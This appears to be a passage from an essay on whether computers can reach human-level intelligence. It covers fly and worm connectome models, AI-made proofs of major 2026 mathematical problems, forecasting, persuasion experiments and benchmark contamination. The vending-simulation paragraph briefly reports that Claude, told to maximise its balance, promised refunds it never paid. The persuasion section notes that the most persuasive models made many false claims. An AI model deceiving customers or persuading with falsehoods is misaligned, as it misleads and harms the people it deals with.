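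The most advanced model is BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024. It has 136 of the worm's neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body moved by 96 muscles. The neurons respond to what the body senses and control its movement, so that it wriggles towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. However, its designers could check only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings of single cells, and they chose the synapse strengths to make the network's activity resemble real recordings.

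Another group trained neural networks on recordings of 284 worms to predict the worm's brain activity, without modeling its wiring. The predictions were good for about 20 time steps, each lasting around 0.7 seconds. The researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps would require data from about 8,400 worms, based on how quickly errors fell as they added data.

The worm is weak evidence against emulation because nobody has yet tried to emulate it with the necessary data. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from those measurements still behaved unlike a worm, and adding more biological detail did not help, sceptics would have a much stronger case.

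### Fly models built from wiring

The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult brain with more than 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, and calculated the effect of neuron A on neuron B as

effect = ± (number of synapses from A to B) × *w*

The sign is positive if A excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. The researchers inferred the sign from the chemical A was likely to release. The constant *w* is the same for every connection, so a connection with 20 synapses has four times the effect of one with five. It was the only number they fitted, and they set it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

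Shiu and colleagues then stimulated other taste neurons in the model, as well as antennal touch neurons that make flies groom. They recorded which neurons became active, and switched some off to see whether the response disappeared. To check the predictions, they imaged activity in real flies, silenced the same neurons genetically, and used light to activate neurons that the model linked to a behaviour. The model was right in 91% of 164 comparisons. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would inhibit feeding.

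That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but feeding and grooming rely on unusually direct paths from the senses to movement. The model's neurons are all silent without input, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also has no electrical synapses, through which current passes directly between cells, and its connections never change.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, filled in missing numbers in a different way. They modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, which repeats nearly the same circuit hundreds of times. The wiring was fixed, but they didn't know how quickly each type of cell responded or how strong its synapses were, so they set those values by training the network to detect motion in clips from an animated film. Although the training used no recordings of neurons, the model's cells developed known properties of the real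 ones, such as responding to movement in one direction. With the wrong wiring or the wrong signs, the model did much worse. This approach depends on knowing what a circuit does, which would be harder for most of a human brain.

On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, made with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. The map covers about 166,700 neurons and is the largest complete connectome so far. Shiu's model covers only the brain, but the new map also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers can use it to follow signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

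### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious. It explains that the team combined existing parts: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model, and a published simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns what the body senses into activity in the brain model, then uses the activity of a few neurons to control the body. One pair of neuron types steers, another type sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying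 commands from the brain to the nerve cord.

The team chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how much each command neuron affects movement. Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs, and they had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The visual model is connected, but Eon Systems calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, so experience does not change the fly's connections.

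Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving human brains for future emulation, called the video misleading. In a real copy, he argued, more than 100,000 neurons would behave as they do in a living fly during the same activities. Neuroscientists cannot build such a copy because they have not catalogued the electrical and molecular behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse. Eon's own description supports his objection. The video shows that Shiu's model can switch plausibly between a few behaviours, but the fly looks lifelike mostly because of its walking, which the brain model does not produce.

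### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington tested how much lifelike movement can reveal about a model. They connected the connectome of a *C. elegans* worm to a simulated fly's body:

1. Signals from the fly's body went into the worm's network.
2. The activity of the worm's motor neurons went into a separate artificial neural network.
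3. That second network controlled the fly's legs. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, until it imitated the way real flies walk.

The resulting animal walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and their wiring did not evolve to coordinate six. The trained network had learned to produce a fly's walk from whatever activity the worm's neurons passed on. Tuthill and his colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless" and say it teaches us nothing about either animal.

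The biology journal *eLife* published the study in August 2026. The journal's assessment rated the evidence for the study's basic claim as solid but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. If a model still walks like a fly after someone replaces the fly's nervous system with a worm's, that one example is enough to show that the model's walk can't be evidence that its nervous system is right. The same doubt applies to any model with a flexible, trained part between the neurons and the body, even if its connectome comes from the correct species.

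In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a network with the layout of a fly's connectome. The network controlled a simulated fly in several kinds of movement and learned from fewer examples than networks with other layouts. This suggests that the fly's wiring is a useful design for a controller, but it does not show that the trained network works the way a fly's brain does.

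The release of the male connectome led to many similar demonstrations, including videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom and controlling a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of those with available source code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had put a flexible trained system on top of the connectome or had changed the connectome's own connections during training. Mineault liked the public's enthusiasm but wrote that in these cases "the connectome is beside the point".

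The model in the worm-and-fly study fails as a copy of a fly, but its simulated legs do follow a fly's gait. The result is still relevant to someone who only wants to know what machines can do, because the model matches an outward ability without copying what normally produces it, much as a pocket calculator can replace a slide rule.

### Testing the wiring without training

Researchers can test what the wiring contributes by comparing an untrained model with a version whose wiring is scrambled. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in October with a female fly's connectome, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Their model has 172,433 neurons and uses the same settings as Shiu's. Two fixed rules connect it to a simulated body. The first makes sensory neurons fire in response to smells and approaching objects. The second converts the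 firing of leg motor neurons into steps and uses certain brain neurons to set the direction.

Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, searched for 32 sources of odour behind walls in nine arenas. In the scrambled version, every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. The results were:

| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
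| Scrambled wiring | 18% |
| Without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

Both wirings used the same rules, so the large difference between them must come from the connectome. But the result is limited, because the steering rule supplies the stepping and turning. The rule uses the output of the mushroom body, so the fly finds food if the wiring carries information about smells to the mushroom body's output neurons. One of the model's steering neurons even turns the simulated body the wrong way, because its effect on the legs is the reverse of its effect in a real fly.

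Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways that earlier experiments had linked to particular behaviours. They wrote down in advance what would count as success, and seven passed. Some of the failures have an identifiable cause. When something looms towards a fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre makes the fly jump. In the model, visual neurons activated the giant fibre, but the giant fibre could not activate the neuron that controls the jumping muscle. In real flies an electrical synapse helps to link these two cells, and the map doesn't include it. When the researchers added a connection to represent it, the signal got through.

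The model could also learn in a limited way. Repeatedly pairing a smell with a dopamine signal weakened some synapses in the mushroom body, and the simulated fly began to avoid a smell it had approached before. But at first, any smell activated about 68% of the cells that represent smells there, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, so the model could barely tell smells apart. It learned about particular smells only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. They also supplied the rule for how synapses change, since a connectome doesn't contain one.

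Another safeguard is to check whether a model's neurons behave like real ones. Researchers from Janelia presented an example at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. They linked the nerve-cord map to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating those neurons also made the simulated fly turn. Because machine learning set part of the model, lifelike walking alone would prove little, but the neural activity is less likely to match by accident.

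### Mouse cortex and human-sized networks

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and light can't reach most of them through the tissue, so researchers model parts of its brain. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a neural network that predicts how the visual cortex responds to what a mouse sees. They trained it on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mice watching natural films. The network also uses data on where the mouse is looking and how fast it is running. Its core captures what the mice have in common, so for a new mouse the researchers retrained only the parts that adapt the core to that animal.

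The network predicted how real neurons would respond to films and other stimuli it had not encountered, so it had learned a regularity in the brain that extends beyond its training examples. But its connections are not those of a mouse, so it imitates the visual cortex without emulating it. It also predicts only how neurons respond to what a mouse sees and does not select the mouse's next action.

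Other groups build models of cortex from its parts. The Blue Brain Project modelled a region of rat cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Nobody had mapped that region's wiring, so a program placed synapses where branches of neighbouring cells came close together, then removed many to match measured densities. The model's spontaneous activity resembled recordings, but very different settings can give similar results, as in the crab's stomach circuit, so the match doesn't prove the wiring is right. The Allen Institute in Seattle has a model of about 230,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. Later experiments confirmed some of its predictions about how cells connect. Another comparison found a mismatch in the electrical currents, which researchers reduced by changing connection strengths and adding feedback.

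At the largest scale, scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai used about 14,000 graphics chips to simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain. It ran 120 times slower than real time, largely because of the delay in sending signals between chips. Schons explains that they extrapolated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The project is useful evidence about hardware, but there is no reason to expect a network with guessed wiring to have the abilities of the person who was scanned.

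### From flies to human abilities

The fly models support a limited form of premise 4. A digital computer simulating very simple neurons can reproduce some of the ways a nervous system turns sensation into action, mainly from a map of the wiring. None of the known failures points to something a computer could not calculate. The giant fibre's signal, for example, needed only one more connection. But the models test the argument from physics only roughly, because they leave out so much that if neurons did something uncomputable, its effects would be hard to distinguish from those of missing data.

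They are even weaker evidence about invention, planning or persuasion. Wiring is similar from one fly to the next, and Mineault notes that it determines much of what a fly's circuits do, while learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex. When a person learns calculus, her synapses change over years. A connectome would record the result at a single moment, after her death. A computer running that connectome with fixed connections might solve a problem she already knew how to solve, but it would not remember the solution the next day. To reproduce her ability to learn, researchers would need to know how synapses change over hours and years, but the microscopes that can map every synapse destroy the brain.

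Cost is another obstacle. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm project and around $100 in recent projects on small animals. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that to map a brain for a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. He thinks the mouse target is within reach because new software cuts the work of correcting traced neurons by a factor of about 80, and tissue expanded with a gel can be imaged with cheaper light microscopes.

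Schons expects accurate emulations of a fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years. If those succeed, he estimates that a mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The human emulation would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without anyone's memories. Hayworth thinks copying an individual human brain will take many decades, perhaps centuries.

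## What machines already do in science, planning and persuasion

Programs that don't copy the brain already do some inventing, planning and persuading on ordinary digital chips, so finding out whether computers can do these things doesn't require a brain emulation. If a program proves a theorem, that shows a computer can prove it at a price someone could afford, however mathematicians do it. But a program's failure at a task doesn't show that computers can't do it, because a later program may succeed.

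A program's success is weaker evidence of intelligence if the program repeated an answer from its training data or if people did the difficult part.

### New mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In suitable units, a fluid that cannot be compressed obeys

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = ν∇²**u** − ∇*p* + **f**

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and **f** any outside force, such as stirring. The second term can concentrate the motion, while the viscosity term spreads it out. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The much simpler equation d*u*/d*t* = *u*² has solutions that do. If *u* starts at 1, then *u* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against such growth, and the question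 was whether it always prevents a blow-up.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, do not always stay smooth. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents running on a model that the public cannot use. They had started only a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026). *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, produced and verified that version in a further 17 hours (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*). The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and moves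 under a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement allows. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that smoothness can also fail without any force.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about prime numbers. In one equivalent form, it limits how far the primes can stray from a smooth estimate. For every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

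|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* / 8π

On the left, π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) is an integral that approximates it. On the right, π is the usual constant. There are 78,498 primes below a million and the estimate is about 78,628, so the error is about 130, well below the limit of 550.

Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. He had made it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed within a day that it is correct:

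1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement and not an easier one.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

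### What the mathematicians and the machines contributed

Human ideas went into the fluid results. The mathematician Tao (2026) explained that Alpöge and Buckmaster's first proofs, which they published in September, extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. That approach builds a solution in stages, each adding small, rapid ripples that the slower flow then amplifies. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

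*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him from there. This took months of expert guidance. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to reporting summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

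So the Riemann proof doesn't show that Claude could have found the route by itself. But Claude did work that Alpöge could not do, and everything Claude contributed was computation. Penrose held that no computer can have mathematical insight. Defending his view now requires arguing that all the insight came from Alpöge, which is hard to reconcile with what Alpöge wrote. It is even harder to argue that a human supplied all the insight for results that needed only one prompt.

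Memory is not a plausible explanation either, because a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. This argument holds only if the problem is truly unsolved. In 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found published solutions that the keeper of a list of open problems had missed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts the criticism that followed. A solution to an obscure problem can easily be forgotten, but a forgotten proof of the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely because number theorists have been searching for one for more than 150 years.

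The mathematical result that eWeek reports was new. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that, as *n* grows, the number of pairs could not exceed *n* by a factor of any fixed positive power of *n*. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that do exceed it by such a factor, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The model was a general-purpose one that OpenAI had not trained specially for mathematics.

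### High-ranking elliptic curves

AI has made less difference to some other mathematical problems. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution in whole numbers is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets it again at *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, which is a solution in fractions. Repeating the process produces infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate infinite families like this one. For *y*² = *x*³ − 2 the rank is 1.

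In September 2026, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude had taken days to beat the record for curves of high rank, which mathematicians had spent years searching for. A month later, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32. The mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) posted the curve's equation, which includes a number with more than 100 digits, on the social network Mastodon.

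Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered this race on 19 November under a headline about AI's "current limits". The AI-assisted searches that raised the record from 29 to 32 relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. They found better examples, but nobody has yet settled whether ranks can grow without limit. There is still a gap between finding examples and answering that question, though Alpöge released the Riemann proof the day after the column appeared.

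### Laboratory science

A computer can check a proof by itself, but ideas in chemistry and biology have to be tested by experiment. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed batches of experiments on making a protein outside living cells, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to decide what to try next, as a human experimenter would. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals, and the experiments involved only one protein.

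In biology, there is more reason to worry that a machine is repeating something it has read. In 2025 Google's "AI co-scientist" took two days to propose an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but had not yet published it. However, the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group, which contained an important part of the answer, so it had much less to work out than it first seemed.

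Medicine supplies a stricter test, because trials measure whether a drug helps patients. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body for treating a lung-scarring disease and to design a molecule that acts on it. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Only 18 patients took that dose, so the benefit is uncertain. Chemists and doctors also did much of the work leading up to these results.

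### Planning and long projects

Planning means choosing steps towards a distant goal and changing them when something goes wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures part of this ability by timing skilled people on software tasks and estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR put this length at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for the model. Companies have since released stronger models.

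An AI system that fails half the time at each stage of a long project can still finish it reliably if tests catch its mistakes and it can try again. With one attempt at each stage, it would complete a ten-stage project only once in 1,024 tries. If a test catches every mistake and the system can make up to ten independent attempts at each stage, it finishes the project 99% of the time. Much of what AI agents achieve in software depends on tests like these.

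Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. The old program already showed what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what to build.

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, let 16 copies of Claude work on a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions. Over two weeks, and for about $20,000, they wrote 100,000 lines of code, and the resulting compiler could compile the Linux operating system. But towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. The compiler's machine code was also less efficient than what a standard compiler produces with its optimisations switched off.

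There are fewer clear tests of how well a machine can run a business. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer. The shop lost money. Later models did better, although staff could still talk them into bad deals.

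Andon Labs, which helped set up the shop, also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, the best result up to then, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. Claude was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it promised refunds that it never paid. These results are too old to show what models can do in December 2026, but they suggest that a system can be very good at long programming tasks and much worse at judging people and prices.

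### Forecasting

A planner also has to judge what is likely to happen. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests on questions about future events, so no contestant can find the answers in old documents. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup the month before. No AI had won the contest until then. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

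Individual forecasts can still be badly wrong. Mowshowitz writes that shortly before Alpöge's announcement, Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05%. Human forecasters on Metaculus also did badly, expecting a proof around 2035.

These contests bear on Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines cannot cope with an open, non-ergodic world, since elections, wars and markets are the kind of process they mean. Machines now forecast such processes about as well as professionals do, though neither group has mastered them.

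### Experiments on persuasion

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers ask people how far they agree with a claim, randomly assign them to different conversations, and then ask again. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time when the two differed in persuasiveness. Without the facts, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

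The human debaters had little reason to try hard. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by paying human persuaders bonuses for success. In their experiment, with 1,242 participants, a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer a quiz taker towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude succeeded 7.6 percentage points more often than the paid persuaders, although its lead shrank as the quiz went on.

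*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) reports the largest of these studies. Almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average conversation with a model moved opinion by about 9 points more than in a control group. A version optimised for persuasion moved it by about 16, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at first. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to include many facts increased persuasiveness much more than tailoring messages to the individual. But the most persuasive versions also made more false claims, and nearly 30% of the optimised version's claims were inaccurate.

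When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its persuasive effect remained. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded after two months.

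Persuasion is harder outside an experiment because people can leave the conversation. In a 2025 study with more than 10,000 participants, Zhongren Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were paying attention. Getting voters to talk to a chatbot was the expensive part. The researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning.

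These experiments show that a computer can persuade people in conversation, often at least as well as the human persuaders it was compared with. The model could not do this just by quoting its training data, because it had to respond to what a particular stranger had just written. The experiments did not test persuasion that depends on long acquaintance, such as talking a business partner out of a decision or holding a political coalition together.

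### Whether human-level intelligence has already arrived

In a February 2026 essay in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that, by reasonable standards, artificial systems with general intelligence already exist. They use a common definition of such a system, one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, and the four ask readers to judge machines in the same way. They argue that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker behavioural evidence than language models already provide. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the essay and records philosophers' reactions.

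Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. A huge table listing a sensible reply to every possible input could in principle pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He added that the table's impossible size doesn't matter, because the example concerns what the word "intelligence" means. Someone who uses the word for what a system can do doesn't need to settle that question. The table is also a poor model of recent achievements, because whoever filled it in would have to know every answer beforehand, and nobody could have written the entry for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026.

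Two other commenters questioned what the essay leaves out. Daniel Story noted that its definition refers to human tasks, some of which involve controlling a body, but that the essay later dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations. Chen and his co-authors admit that language models don't do this as people do, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner thought this dismissed the issue too quickly, and he has a point, since human cognitive work includes choosing what to work on.

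The dispute is partly about which tasks to count. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" is a comparison rather than a definition, and that a claim of general intelligence has no exact meaning until someone specifies the tasks, their relative frequency and the resources allowed. It also proves that a small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a machine qualifies. For example, if the pass mark is 95% and a machine succeeds at everything except tasks that need hands, it passes when those tasks make up 5% of the test but fails when they make up 6%.

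The argument that brain algorithms can run on chips does not depend on where anyone sets the threshold for human-level intelligence. If one program can do a task and another can do a second task, a larger program could contain both, provided it can also select the right one for each situation. General-purpose models already do this across many subjects. The essay's critics are right that present systems lack some human abilities, but each ability that machines acquire leaves fewer to support the argument that they can't reach human-level intelligence.

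### Benchmarks and contamination

Landgrebe and Smith reply that high scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, do not measure intelligence. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from public projects. Leading models scored around 80% on it. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because their training data included them, a problem known as contamination. Leading models at first scored only about 23% on a newer benchmark with private code, although its problems were also longer and harder.

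Contamination also affects tests outside software. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which some commercial models could fill in a wrong answer that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which suggests the models had seen the question before. Companies also tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, and published only the best. These are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

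These errors are good reason to distrust a table of scores, but some of them make the machines look worse than they are. The OpenAI audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, which is 82 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If a correct solution would fail on all 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so a score of 80% might be nearly as good as the test allows. Passing the tests can also overstate the quality of the work. METR asked project maintainers to review passing solutions by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, and the maintainers would have rejected about half.

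Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove their claim that human-level machines are impossible. They predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training data, and cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) as support. In that study, researchers at Apple gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Moving a tower of *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, and the models failed when the towers grew tall. Ten discs require 1,023 moves, and many people would also make mistakes writing them all out. Critics found that some of the other puzzles in the study had no solution.

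Landgrebe and Smith's prediction has since failed in mathematics. The proofs of 2026 were not in any training data, and nobody could have tuned a model to answers that did not yet exist. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that mathematics, unlike ordinary life, is a closed world with fixed rules. That distinction is fair, but relying on it would narrow their original prediction. It also would not apply to the Metaculus questions, which concern events in the open world that had not yet happened, or to the conversations in which models changed strangers' minds.

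Their doubt still holds in a narrower form, because many human tasks have results that people can't check quickly or definitively, and machines have a thinner record on those tasks. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test. On testable tasks, developers can let a model try millions of times and reinforce whatever succeeds.

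### Where people still lead

People are still better than machines at making new mathematics understandable. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks the November results by how well mathematicians have digested them. The proof for a fluid without viscosity ranks first, because it was written up for human readers, and the Riemann proof ranks last. Alpöge said the Riemann proof would fill about 60,000 pages if written out, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). An earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), became clear only after human experts had unpacked it.

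This matters because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is, so a correct answer that no one can follow is worth less to them than an explanation. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Buckmaster's comparison of the Navier–Stokes result to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics too.

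People also chose the problems. OpenAI's October results may have needed only one prompt each, but someone wrote those prompts. Alpöge decided which approach to the Riemann hypothesis was worth months of effort. No experiment has shown that a machine given a field but no question can reliably find the questions that experts later judge most important.

People are also still better at physical work, even in highly automated laboratories. They load the machines, notice a smell or a leak, and improvise when a part breaks. Some of this is manual skill, and some is cognitive work that depends on being able to sense and handle things in the room.

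## Which algorithms human-level intelligence needs

All four premises of the argument could be true even if nobody knows what program to write. Byrnes admits in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* that the brain's algorithm is "as yet unknown to science". In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) thought that software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

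Proving that a program exists often doesn't help anyone find it. Suppose one program just prints "yes" and another just prints "no". One of them correctly answers whether anything lives in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa, so a correct program exists, but nobody knows which one it is. Trying every possible program is hopeless too, because there are about 10<sup>301</sup> strings of just 1,000 binary digits, and a useful program would be much longer. The search needs guidance, which AI researchers usually provide by making the machine learn.

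### Learning algorithms and learned algorithms

A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system changes with experience, and a learned algorithm is the skill or procedure it ends up with. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small transformer that had learned to add as if on a clock face with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The learning algorithm repeatedly measured the network's errors and adjusted each connection strength to reduce them. It contained no instructions about angles, but when the researchers analyzed the trained network, they found that the learned algorithm turned the numbers into angles and combined them with the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

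To build a machine that proves theorems or plans harvests, researchers therefore need a learning algorithm, a starting structure and experience that together produce those skills. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which guarantees that every learning method does badly on some source of data. The Ingenia theorem is a related result about speed. But people are not universal learners either, and a machine only needs a method that suits the world people live in.

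### The argument from evolution

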